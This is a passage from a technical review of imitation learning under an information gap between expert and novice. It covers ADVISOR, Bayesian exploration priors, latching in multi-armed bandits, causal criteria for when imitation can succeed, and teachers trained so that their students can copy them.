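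Mammadov and colleagues, whose remedy is to change the expert, ran a similar test with a control. Their agent starts in the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and has 60 steps to reach one of four corners, which only the expert knows. The expert always succeeded. Cloned novices succeeded in 24 per cent of episodes, about as often as an agent that guesses one corner and never tries another. Novices trained with DAgger succeeded in 38 per cent, and novices trained by reinforcement learning alone always succeeded. An agent can visit all four corners in 28 steps, so it can succeed every time without knowing which corner is the goal.

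Mammadov and colleagues then showed the novices everything the expert saw. Cloning and DAgger succeeded every time, which is good evidence that the hidden corner had caused the failures. They also tested reinforcement learning with an added term for agreeing with the expert. With the corner hidden, reinforcement learning worked perfectly on its own, but adding this term reduced its success rate to 28 per cent of episodes.

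Imitating a better-informed expert can work better than learning alone. In another task, the novice must collect five boxes in a room. The expert knows where all the boxes are, but the novice has only a camera. Novices trained with DAgger collected 84 per cent of the boxes, and those trained with reinforcement learning collected 78 per cent. DAgger probably did better because the novice can copy the expert well whenever a box is in view.

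Weihs and colleagues' results in realistic simulated homes suggest that it matters which information the novice lacks. In one task, the novice knows the direction and distance to its goal but lacks the map, and imitation reached the goal in 76.7 per cent of episodes, about as often as reinforcement learning (79.0 per cent). In the other, the novice knows only what kind of object to find, and imitation succeeded in 13.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 31.6 per cent for reinforcement learning.

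A stronger expert can even produce a weaker novice. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained a video-and-language navigation model to find as many objects of a given type as possible in a limited number of steps. One expert knew where every target was. The other knew only the room contents it had seen, and relied on general expectations about which objects each kind of room tends to contain.

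| Targets found | Within 400 steps | Within 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows every location | 99.8% | 100% |
| Expert that has to search | 91.6% | 98.0% |
| Novice trained on the first expert | 45.0% | 65.5% |
| Novice trained on the second expert | 58.0% | 72.7% |

From the same starting view, the fully informed expert may turn left in one house and right in another, so a novice can learn only the average of the two. Meher and colleagues caution that their experts also planned differently, so hidden information may not explain the whole difference. They tested on 100 episodes in ten homes, and the novices' confidence intervals overlap.

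### Imitating only where the expert can be copied

Weihs and colleagues propose that a novice should imitate the expert where it can reproduce the expert's choice, and learn from reward everywhere else. Their method, ADVISOR (from "adaptive insubordination"), gives each state a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\mathbb E_\mu\Big[w(S)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\pi^E(S),\pi(f(S))\big)+\big(1-w(S)\big)\,L_{\mathrm{RL}}(S)\Big].$$

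The first term is the cross-entropy from before, and $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning method such as PPO.

To set the weight, ADVISOR has to estimate how well imitation could work in each state. The novice's network therefore has a second output, the auxiliary policy $\pi^{\mathrm{aux}}$, which trains by imitation alone and does not control the novice. The weight falls as the auxiliary policy departs from the expert:

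$$w(s)=\exp\!\Big(-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^E(s)\,\big\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{aux}}(f(s))\big)\Big).$$

For an expert that always takes one particular action, this simplifies to $w=p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the auxiliary policy's probability of that action. In the corridor, $p$ is $1/2$ until an end comes into view. With $\alpha=4$, the smallest value in the door experiments, this makes $w$ equal to $1/16$, and the novice learns mainly from reward. Once the novice sees an end, $p$ and $w$ are close to 1, and it copies the expert's walk to the goal. At the choice of doors, $p$ is $1/3$, so $w$ is $1/81$.

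ADVISOR scored 1 on the poisoned doors, the most that any uninformed policy can get. The novice probably learns from reward to avoid the unlocked doors, then learns the code from the expert. The expert would never choose the locked door, but it can label the right digit once the novice is at that door. The novice can reproduce those labels because the code never changes.

Two variants support this explanation. One applied ADVISOR's imitation term only to recordings of the expert, which never include the code, and scored 0. The other ran ADVISOR after a phase of ordinary imitation and scored about $-0.1$, so it could not reliably undo habits the novice had already acquired. The main results table lists only the best of the four ADVISOR variants, which makes the approach look more robust than it was.

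In another test, the novice had to cross a dark grid with deadly lava and could press a switch to turn on the light. The expert knew the map and walked the shortest path in the dark, so it never pressed the switch. In the version where one press lit the grid for the rest of the episode, ADVISOR scored 0.80 out of 1. Every method without ADVISOR scored 0, as did the ADVISOR variants that began with imitation or relied on recordings.

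On a larger lava grid with the light on from the start, plain ADVISOR scored 0.18, cloning scored 0.88, and ADVISOR with recordings scored 0.96. Exploration in lava usually ends early, so a novice that generates its own training data may seldom see the later part of the route. In the simulated homes, ADVISOR reached a known goal in 88.2 per cent of episodes, well above the other methods. When the task was to find an object, ADVISOR succeeded in 29.9 per cent of episodes, slightly less often than reinforcement learning alone, though it learned faster.

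One weakness of ADVISOR's weight is that it measures whether the novice can copy an action, which does not guarantee that the action is right for the novice. Suppose a sign at the start of a maze shows where the goal is, and the expert always walks past the sign because it already knows. The novice can copy that first step perfectly, so ADVISOR would give imitation almost full weight and discourage the novice from stopping to read the sign.

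The other weakness is that the weight depends on the true state, including its hidden part. In the example with three similar states, $\alpha=4$ gives the most common state a weight of 0.13 and the rarest a weight of 0.0001. The remaining imitation therefore pulls the novice towards the expert's most common action. Weihs and colleagues suggest a fix, averaging the divergence over states that look alike, but they did not test it.

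Unlike plain cloning, ADVISOR needs a reward signal and an environment where the novice can act during training. The version that solved the poisoned doors task also needs an expert that can provide actions for situations it would never enter itself.

### Putting a price on exploration

Many tasks have no reward signal to learn from. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by watching recordings of people. People can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but a robot without touch would have to turn the fruit and inspect it from all sides, which the recordings never show.

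Their method, BIG, infers the reward from the recordings and then works out how an agent without the expert's information should pursue it. They illustrate it with a version of a classic problem in which one door hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. The agent can listen for the tiger before choosing, but loses 1 point by doing so. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. If listening is perfectly reliable and we ignore discounting, the cloned novice opens a door at random and averages $-45$ points, while an agent that listens first earns 9.

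BIG begins with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a probability distribution over reward functions. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert favours actions with a high expected return, given the hidden fact. The method therefore has to infer that fact for each recording. In one experiment, the expert had to take an unpleasant detour 90 per cent of the time. A version that ignored the hidden fact learned a misleading reward because it treated the detour as the expert's preference. A policy trained on the full version's reward did as well as one trained on the true reward.

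The designers still can't infer the value of listening from the recordings, because a reward function that makes listening as bad as meeting the tiger fits the recordings just as well as the true one. In the second stage, they therefore list the states in which the agent may explore and assign each a reward of $k\,r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. They express their uncertainty about $k$ as a prior distribution.

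For the tiger problem, $r_{\max}$ is 10, and the true loss of 1 point for listening corresponds to $k=-0.1$. Listening once and then opening the safe door earns $10k+10$ points, which is better than a blind guess on average whenever $k>-5.5$. The designers' estimate of $k$ can therefore be very rough if listening once reveals where the tiger is. When listening is unreliable, $k$ also affects how often the agent listens before it opens a door.

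In the last stage, BIG trains a policy in a simulator using the combined rewards. The policy uses the agent's whole history, so the agent can start with equal belief in both doors, listen, and choose once it is confident enough. This is reinforcement learning with an inferred reward, and the expert's actions are no longer targets.

In the experiments, agents with a higher average $k$ listened more and found the gold more often, though at $k=1$ some never stopped listening. Vuorio and colleagues also tested a maze that the agent saw as an image. Without the prior on exploration, the agent's first choice of door was random. With a suitable prior, it performed about as well as an agent trained on a hand-written reward. A middle range of $k$ worked, while values above it led to too much exploration and values below it to too little.

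BIG needs no reward signal and no expert to answer questions, but it needs a simulator, features for building the reward, and a list of states where exploration is safe. In these experiments the agents also used the exact probabilities for the hidden fact, which a larger application would have to estimate. Vuorio and colleagues argue that some prior knowledge about exploration is unavoidable, because the expert's recordings cannot show which unvisited states are safe. In the poisoned doors, for example, nothing in the recordings indicates that the locked door is worth 1 point rather than $-2$, so the designers would have to supply that value.

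## A slot machine with one right arm: mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

A novice at the poisoned doors chooses once per episode, so whatever it learns from opening a door comes too late to use. If it could choose repeatedly while the hidden fact stayed the same, it could work out what the expert knows. Cloning can prevent this, because a novice trained that way may treat its own guesses as the expert's.

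*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on a multi-armed bandit, and Swamy and colleagues analysed a more general version. The machine has $K$ arms, one of which is chosen at random to be correct for the whole episode. After each pull, the machine shows a plus for the correct arm and a minus for any other, but it shows the wrong sign with probability $\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}$. The expert knows the correct arm and pulls it with probability $1-\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}$. Otherwise it pulls one of the other arms at random. A correct pull is worth 1 point, but the novice never sees the points. It trains on recordings of the expert's pulls and the signs that followed.

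The novice can catch up here because a wrong pull loses only one point and leaves the machine unchanged. If it tries every arm often enough and counts the signs, it will find the correct arm, unless the signs are wrong exactly half the time and so carry no information. In a long episode, the restricted optimum is higher than the expert's return, since an expert with $\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}=0.1$ earns only 0.9 points per pull. An imitator aims for 0.9 because it also copies the expert's errors.

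### What one losing pull does

Suppose there are five arms, the expert errs with probability 0.1, and the sign is wrong with probability 0.2. To predict the expert's next pull, the novice has to infer which arm $c$ is correct. In the recordings, the expert's pulls $a_i$ and the signs $o_i$ are both evidence, and Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p_{\text{clone}}(c\mid h)\;\propto\;p(c)\prod_i \pi^E(a_i\mid c)\,P(o_i\mid a_i,c),$$

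where $h$ is the history so far. The novice then acts on the average of the expert's pull probabilities, weighted by this belief. With enough recordings and a good enough memory, cloning converges to exactly this rule, which is policy averaging applied to whole histories.

Now the novice plays alone, with no information at first, so it pulls an arm at random. Suppose the arm is wrong and the machine shows a minus. An expert would have pulled this arm with probability 0.9 if it were correct, and with probability $0.1/4=0.025$ if a particular other arm were correct, so the cloned novice counts its own pull as evidence of 36 to 1 for the arm. A minus has probability 0.2 if the arm is correct and 0.8 if it is not, so the novice counts the minus as evidence of 4 to 1 against the arm. Since $36\times\tfrac14=9$, the novice ends up with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the arm it just tried over any other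 given arm.

But the novice chose the arm at random, so the pull is no evidence of which arm is correct. The minus is the only evidence, and the correct odds are 1 to 4.

| After one wrong pull and a minus | Cloned novice | Correct inference |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for the tried arm against any other | 9 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Belief that the tried arm is correct | 69% | 6% |
| Chance of pulling it again | 63% | 8% |

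A second minus on the same arm raises the cloned novice's odds to 81 to 1, and each further minus multiplies them by nine. This is latching: the more often the novice loses, the more certain it becomes that the arm is correct. If it stays with whichever arm it tried first, it has the correct arm in a fifth of episodes and earns an average of 0.2 points per pull, 0.7 less than the expert.

Engineers observed latching in practice before anyone analyzed it in the bandit problem. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier reports of driving systems that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes the common remedy of hiding the vehicle's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network has to use other cues. This may weaken the habit, but it also removes some of the history a novice could use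 to infer a hidden fact.

### Actions as interventions

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that holds it. A model of the expert's behaviour correctly predicts that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. If the model chooses the box itself, it has to choose at random, yet it still predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct prediction is a prize half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

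The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused the choice. When the novice chooses without knowing the location, that causal link is missing. The standard notation for an action set from outside in this way, an intervention, is $do(a)$. Past actions that count as interventions contribute no factor to the belief:

$$p_{\text{int}}(c\mid h)\;\propto\;p(c)\prod_i P(o_i\mid a_i,c).$$

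The factor of 36 disappears, leaving the factor of 1/4. The novice still averages the expert's pulls over its belief, but that belief now depends only on the outcomes of its own pulls.

This is equivalent to Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. Before each pull, the novice draws an arm at random according to its current belief and acts as the expert would if that arm were correct. A doubtful arm still has some chance of being drawn, so the novice keeps testing it until the signs rule it out.

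Ortega and colleagues show six runs of twenty pulls on a noisier machine. The expert pulls the correct arm 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent. The correct arm pays out on 75 per cent of pulls and the others on 25 per cent. In three runs, the novice treats its own past pulls as evidence, and two of these runs end with it pulling mostly a wrong arm. In the other three, it treats them as interventions, and at least four of the last five pulls in each run are of the correct arm. These results agree with the calculation, but six runs can only illustrate the difference.

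A neural network can learn the correct belief without any built-in notion of cause. Ortega and colleagues propose a method called counterfactual teaching. During training, the novice predicts which arm the expert would pull, then pulls an arm itself. The expert reveals which arm it would have pulled, and the loss depends on the probability the novice gave that arm, regardless of which arm the novice pulled.

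This works because the expert labels episodes that the novice produced. In the five-arm example, the first arm is correct in only 6 per cent of the training episodes in which the novice pulled it at random and saw a minus, so the expert seldom labels it as the right choice. Among recorded episodes in which the expert pulled the first arm and saw a minus, that arm is correct in 69 per cent. Both frequencies are right for their own data, but cloning fails because it applies the expert's odds to the novice's histories.

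Counterfactual teaching collects its data much as DAgger does, but for a different reason. DAgger was developed to handle situations missing from the recordings, and a novice that could already predict the expert perfectly would gain little from it. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert acts on a hidden fact, neither more recorded data nor a more flexible model removes the novice's bias.

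### Sharp boundaries

Swamy and colleagues compared the two beliefs over many combinations of expert error and feedback error. Their learners were Bayesian calculations with known probabilities, so too little data or poor training could not affect the outcome. Each learner made 2,000 pulls on a five-armed machine, and the results are averages over 100 trials. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert in every setting except the one with useless feedback. The learner that treated its pulls as the expert's matched the expert in only some settings, and a small change in either error rate could make it fail.

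The boundaries are sharp because small differences accumulate. Suppose the novice keeps pulling the same wrong arm. On average, each pull changes the logarithm of its odds for that arm, against the correct one, by

$$\log\frac{(K-1)(1-\varepsilon_{\text{exp}})}{\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}}\;-\;(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{obs}})\log\frac{1-\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}}.$$

The first term is the false evidence from the novice's own pull, and the second is the true evidence from the sign, allowing for signs that are wrong. If their sum is positive, the novice becomes ever more certain of the wrong arm, and if it is negative, the novice eventually gives that arm up. Over 2,000 pulls, even a small positive or negative sum decides the outcome.

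With five arms and an expert that errs 10 per cent of the time, the novice escapes only if the sign is wrong in less than about 2.3 per cent of pulls. If the expert errs 40 per cent of the time, the false evidence per pull falls from 36:1 to 6:1, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. The novice's occasional pulls of other arms raise these limits to roughly 3 and 14 per cent. A better expert is therefore more dangerous to clone, because its choices reveal more about the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues found the same tendency, and explain that an expert that errs more often produces histories more like those of a novice choosing at random.

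In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) tested whether trained networks behave like these calculations. They used the noisier machine of Ortega and colleagues with episodes of 100 pulls, and generated fresh expert data for every update so that the networks could not overfit. Over ten runs, a cloned recurrent network closely matched the mistaken belief. It predicted the expert's actions well on the expert's own histories but did much worse than the expert when it played the machine itself.

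### When the gap closes

Swamy and colleagues extend the argument from the bandit to other tasks with a hidden fact that stays fixed through the episode. They call a novice asymptotically value-equivalent if its average imitation gap, the shortfall per step, tends to zero as the episode gets longer. Their guarantee requires identifiability, meaning that the history eventually reveals as much about the hidden fact as is needed to judge an action. Let $f(s,a,c)$ be any function that might describe the expert's expected return after action $a$ in state $s$ with hidden fact $c$. For each such $f$, there has to be a function $\tilde f(h,a)$ of the history alone such that

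$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\;\sup_{\pi,\,a}\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[f(s_T,a,c)-\tilde f(h_T,a)\big]=0.$$

The result also depends on recoverability. The constant $H$ is the most that one action can change the total reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is like the constant $u$ in Ross and colleagues' analysis of DAgger. In the bandit, $H$ is below 1 because a wrong pull affects nothing later.

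The on-policy error $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ measures how far the novice's action at step $t$ falls short of the expert's, judged by $\tilde f$, in histories that the novice has produced. The off-policy error $\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ measures the mismatch in histories that the expert has produced, which are the only ones a cloned novice trains on. The bounds are

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathrm{AIG}\le H\,\limsup_{t\to\infty}\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(t)
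\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathrm{AIG}\le\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(t)+\delta(t)\big),$$

where $\delta(t)$ is what the history at step $t$ still fails to reveal about $f$.

Early mistakes matter only in the off-policy bound. On-policy, an error at step $t$ loses at most about $H\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ points in total, so any fixed number of early errors becomes negligible when divided by the episode length $T$. Off-policy, one error may spoil all the remaining steps, so the possible loss grows with $T$ and dividing by $T$ does not remove it.

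Suppose the error is 0.01 at each of the first 20 steps and zero afterwards, with $H=5$ and $\delta=0$. The errors sum to 0.2, so the on-policy loss is at most $5\times0.2=1$ point. That is at most 0.001 points per step in an episode of 1,000 steps, and it tends to zero as episodes get longer. The off-policy bound stays at 0.2 points per step however long the episode lasts. Early errors are unavoidable when a fact is hidden, because the novice starts each episode without knowing it.

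Swamy and colleagues use the example of a cliff to show that early errors can have this effect. At step $t$, the novice steps off with probability $1/(t+1)$, and after a fall it earns nothing more. Its error tends to zero, but its chance of surviving $T$ steps is only $1/(T+1)$. The example has no hidden information, and the on-policy bound would not help either, because no one can recover from a fall, which makes $H$ as large as the rest of the episode.

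The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for tasks with irreversible errors or for a novice's performance in a short episode. Even in a long episode, any fixed loss at the start, such as the perfect imitator's 81 extra steps in the lighthouse corridor, does not affect the limit.

Identifiability also requires the history to reveal the hidden fact whichever policy produced it, including one that never investigates. Swamy and colleagues meet this condition in the bandit by assuming that the learner sometimes pulls an arm it didn't intend to, so that it keeps sampling every arm. In the tiger problem, a novice that never listens learns nothing about the tiger until it has opened a door.

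### Running at a hidden speed

Swamy and colleagues also trained networks on two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each episode has a random target speed, and the reward falls with the distance from that speed and with the effort used. The expert sees the target. In HalfCheetah, the novice sees only whether it is running too slowly or too fast. In Ant, it sees nothing about the target for 200 steps and then sees the exact value.

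The novices started from 25 recorded episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Some used only the current observation, while others also had the last five states and four actions. Cloned novices with this history earned less reward than those without it, on both bodies. DAgger novices had no comparable drop. In HalfCheetah, DAgger novices with the history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than those without it.

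The cloned novices with and without history had the same recordings, so the loss from adding history is what one would expect from latching. The evidence that history helps on-policy learners is weaker. A window of five steps covers little of an episode, and in Ant it cannot reveal the target before step 200 or add information about it afterwards. DAgger also collected many new episodes with expert labels, so comparing it with cloning mixes the benefit of on-policy correction with that of additional data, although the training time was the same. Each result is an average of only four runs.

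Vuorio and colleagues ran similar tests with unlimited expert data. They used a running task with a target speed, a lunar lander in which the controls for the left and right engines might be swapped, and an ant that had to find a goal from noisy hints. Cloned recurrent networks did much worse on all three than networks that were given the hidden fact, while networks trained with DAgger quickly came close to the informed networks' performance.

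Swamy and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for methods that infer a reward from the recordings and then practise in the environment. These methods do not need an expert to answer questions, but they can be hard to train in practice. Vuorio and colleagues tried GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which rewards the novice when a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. On the lander, GAIL did better than cloning but worse than their own method. On the other two tasks, it did worse than cloning. It failed on the bandit because a policy that always makes the same choice can maximise GAIL's reward even when the expert's choices are random.

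### Learning from recordings without latching

If an expert can't answer questions during training, counterfactual teaching is impossible, and recordings can't easily replace it. If the novice pulls the second arm where the recorded expert pulled the first, the recording doesn't show which sign the second arm would have produced. Another recording may begin with the second arm, but the correct arm may have been different in that episode. Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem and suggested that solving it would require assumptions about the hidden fact.

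Vuorio and colleagues solved it under strong assumptions. They assumed that the hidden fact stays fixed within each recording, that there are infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, and that the expert keeps trying every action in every state. In the bandit, the noisy expert eventually pulls each arm many times, so counting the signs in one recording shows which arm was correct. From enough recordings, the novice can learn separately how the expert acts when each arm is correct and how the machine responds. It can then leave the expert's factor out of its belief when it plays.

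Their practical method replaces the endless recordings with exploration by the novice. One network learns to infer the hidden fact from episodes of the novice acting. Because the novice's actions do not depend on the hidden fact, the network learns to rely on their consequences. It then labels the expert's recordings with the facts it infers, and a second network clones the expert's actions given those labels. The method reached the correct belief in the bandit, matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third. It needs access to the environment, but it does not need a reward or an expert to query during training.

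### Exploring by imitating an expert that never explores

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* uses the same principle in a method called ASTEROID. Suppose one of three doors hides a reward, which stays behind that door for several episodes. At first, the novice picks doors at random. In the next round of training, the novice plays one episode, and then the expert plays one with the reward behind the same door. The novice learns to predict the expert's actions given what happened in its own attempt. If that attempt failed, the expert always goes to one of the other two doors, so the novice learns to try a new one. In a further round, the novice makes two attempts before the expert plays, and it learns to go to the last door if both fail.

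The expert never searches, but the novice can learn to search from its own failures combined with the expert's answers. Under the paper's assumptions, the novice's error relative to posterior sampling grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If the novice learns from a fixed set of histories instead, the error can grow with the square of that number.

ASTEROID trains on whole stretches of the expert's behaviour, which encourages the novice to pursue one possibility for a while instead of switching at every step as the lighthouse imitator does. DAgger with step-by-step labels did worse than cloning in these tests. Labels on the novice's own path are evidently not enough if the novice cannot use its history properly or stick to a plan.

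Over ten trials in which a real robot arm had to find and lift a cube without cameras, ASTEROID's success rate was 40 percentage points higher than ordinary cloning's. However, ASTEROID inherits a weakness from posterior sampling. The novice explores only by doing what the expert would do if some possibility were true. This is enough for choosing a slot machine arm or a door, where trying an option also tests it, but it does not lead the novice to read the sign in the maze or listen for the tiger, because an informed expert would never do either.

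### When a causal diagram rules imitation out

Conclusions from research on causal inference appear more pessimistic. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) asked when a novice can match an expert's reward exactly, using only recordings and a diagram of what causes what. In their example, a novice learns to drive from drone footage of highway traffic. The drivers in the footage react to the tail light of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show.

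In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The visible traffic $Z$ and the tail light $L$ are independent coin tosses. The driver earns 1 point for accelerating when $Z$ and $L$ are equal, or for not accelerating when they differ. A driver who sees both always earns the point. The recorded action looks like a coin toss to an imitator who sees only $Z$, so a perfect clone earns 0.5 points on average, and no policy that uses only $Z$ can do better.

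Their criterion applies to a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, after the arrows leaving the action are deleted. Any remaining statistical link between action and reward must come from common causes. If the novice observes a set of variables that blocks all these links, it can copy the expert's action given those variables and obtain the same distribution of rewards. If no such set exists, no policy computed from the recordings can match the expert in every model that fits the diagram. On the highway, the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward, and the novice cannot block that link. If the tail light affected the reward only through the driver's action, cloning from $Z$ would be enough.

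The criterion also identifies variables that the novice should ignore. In an experiment based on real traffic recordings, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car on the left. This braking depended on the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. A novice that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the expert's reward distribution to within a total difference of 0.002. For a novice that also used the braking, the difference was 0.29, so the additional information made cloning worse, as the history did in HalfCheetah.

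When the test fails, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that imitation will succeed, but the actual probabilities may still allow it. In one example, the expert uses a hidden fact to succeed 82 per cent of the time, and a novice that always takes the same action succeeds just as often.

In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021) extended the criterion to a sequence of actions. They check each action in a diagram where all later actions already follow the novice's policy. An early action may then fail the criterion without doing harm if later actions cancel its effect on the reward. The extended criterion differs from the usual condition for estimating the effect of a sequence of actions, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples where one holds and the other does not.

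Zhang and colleagues require the novice to match the expert's distribution of rewards exactly. By this standard, imitation in the bandit is impossible, because the correct arm determines both the expert's first pull and its reward, and the novice has no information about the correct arm before that pull. Swamy and colleagues reply that the impossibility results depend on hidden information that changes during the episode and shows its effect only once. If the hidden fact is fixed, the novice can use all the earlier evidence about it when choosing later pulls. The two results do not conflict, because Swamy and colleagues require only that the average shortfall per step shrink to zero as the episode gets longer.

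*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied the causal criterion to tasks with hundreds of steps or more. In one, an ant-like robot walks through a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass predicts the expert's turns in the recordings, but the relation changes with the wind, so the method excludes the compass. It also considers only a short window of recent steps to keep the calculation manageable.

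Methods that used all the observations almost never reached the goal. The best causal methods, which also involved practice in the environment, achieved about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average. Simply cloning the expert from the right variables achieved 89 per cent in a medium maze, 71 per cent in a large one, and only 31 per cent when a humanoid body needed more than 1,000 steps. Choosing the right variables removes the misleading evidence, but small errors still build up over a long route. The method also requires the causal diagram, which the researchers could supply because they had built the tasks.

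### Noise that the expert cannot see

In the bandit, everything hidden from the novice is known to the expert. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what the expert knows, $u^o_t$, from noise that neither agent sees, $u^\varepsilon_t$. Their example is an airline that sets ticket prices. Its staff know about seasonal demand and special events, which the recordings leave out. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the recorded prices, but the staff do not know these costs when they choose a profit margin. The recorded action is

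$$a_t=\pi^E(s_t,u^o_t)+u^\varepsilon_t.$$

A novice should infer $u^o_t$ as well as it can, because the expert's choice depends on it, but should not copy $u^\varepsilon_t$. Ordinary cloning cannot separate them, since the noise also affects the situations in the recordings and can last for several steps. Shao and colleagues assume that it lasts for fewer than $k$ steps. The history $h_{t-k}$ up to $k$ steps ago then contains no information about the current noise, though it still helps to predict the current situation. Such a variable is called an instrument. They look for a policy $\pi$ whose errors average to zero given the older history:

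$$\mathbb E\big[a_t-\pi(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0.$$

In the ticket task and on three simulated bodies, their method earned more reward than cloning, with or without the history, and more than a method that corrected only for the noise. When the noise lasted 20 steps, its advantage over the noise-only method in the ticket task almost disappeared, because a history that old contains little information about current demand.

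Their bound on the total shortfall is $T^2(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu+2\delta)$, where $T$ is the length of the episode, $\varepsilon$ is the training error, $\nu$ measures how weak the instrument is, $c$ depends on the noise, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's knowledge the history does not reveal. The shortfall may therefore grow with the square of the episode's length, as with other methods that learn only from recordings. Latching also remains possible, because without noise of this kind the method's target is the expert's average action given the expert's own history, the same target that makes a cloned novice latch in the bandit.

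The method also requires that the noise is added to the action and that the designers know an upper limit for $k$. They generally cannot confirm this limit from the data, although tests can rule out some unsuitable instruments. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that identifies a valid instrument from the data if the paper's own model of the noise is correct.

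## Teachers trained so that their students can copy them

Most of the methods so far change how the novice learns and leave the expert as it is. In robotics, the expert is often a neural network, called the teacher. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator that supplies the exact position of every object, then train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions from camera images. Because they train both networks, they can also change the teacher so that the student can copy it.

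*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives a small example, a mild version of the tiger problem in which opening the safe door earns 1 point and opening the other door earns nothing. Listening reveals where the tiger is but subtracts 0.1 points. The informed teacher opens the safe door without listening and earns 1. A student that copies it doesn't listen either, so it chooses at random and averages 0.5.

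Suppose the teacher listens first, although it already knows where the tiger is. It then earns 0.9 instead of the 1.0 that full information allows. The student can copy both steps, because it has heard the tiger by the time it has to choose a door, so it also earns 0.9. A student without the teacher's information can't earn more than that, so only the teacher earns less than it could.

### A penalty for outrunning the student

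Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, start from a known limit on how far a student can fall behind. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities, averaged over the situations the teacher visits. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size and each step shrinks later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, then

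$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $\pi_S$ the student's. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, two returns can never differ by more than 200, and the bound falls below 200 only when $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.00005. It therefore cannot predict a student's score, but it does identify a quantity to reduce.

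Engineers normally reduce the divergence by training the student. Messikommer and colleagues also train the teacher to reduce it, by maximising

$$\mathbb E\big[\,r(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At the two doors, a teacher that opens the safe door at once differs from its coin-tossing student by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so its penalised score is $1-0.69\lambda$. A teacher that listens first scores 0.9 with no penalty, which is better if $\lambda$ is above about 0.14.

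The gradient of this objective has two parts. The first treats disagreement as lost reward, which steers the teacher away from situations where the student cannot copy it. The second directly pulls the teacher's action probabilities towards the student's in the situations the teacher visits. For continuous actions such as joint movements, the divergence is essentially the squared difference between the two average actions, divided by the variance of the teacher's actions. The loss is therefore large when the teacher's actions vary little and the student disagrees. Training can lower the loss by making the teacher's actions more varied, which also helps the teacher find behaviour that the student can copy.

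Calculating the penalty requires the student's action at every step, and simulating a camera image each time would be slow. Messikommer and colleagues therefore add a proxy student, a third network that predicts the student's actions from the teacher's own inputs. In one of their tasks, only 128 of 4,096 parallel simulations had to produce images.

Training repeats three phases:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator, and the program subtracts the penalty from its reward.
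2. The teacher updates its policy with PPO, and the same update pulls its actions towards those of the proxy.
3. In an alignment step, the student trains on situations for which both kinds of observation exist. Its internal features move towards the teacher's, and the proxy's features move towards the student's. The teacher does not change in this phase.

All three networks share the final layer that turns features into actions. This layer trains only on the teacher's task reward, so the student only needs to learn to extract the right features from its images.

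### A maze, a quadrotor and a drawer

The first test uses a 21-by-21 grid with a 15-by-15 maze in the middle. A random path leads through the maze, and the rest of the maze is lava. Stepping on lava ends the episode. The teacher can tell path from lava, but to the student both are occupied squares. Reaching the target earns 10 points, and each new path square earns 0.5.

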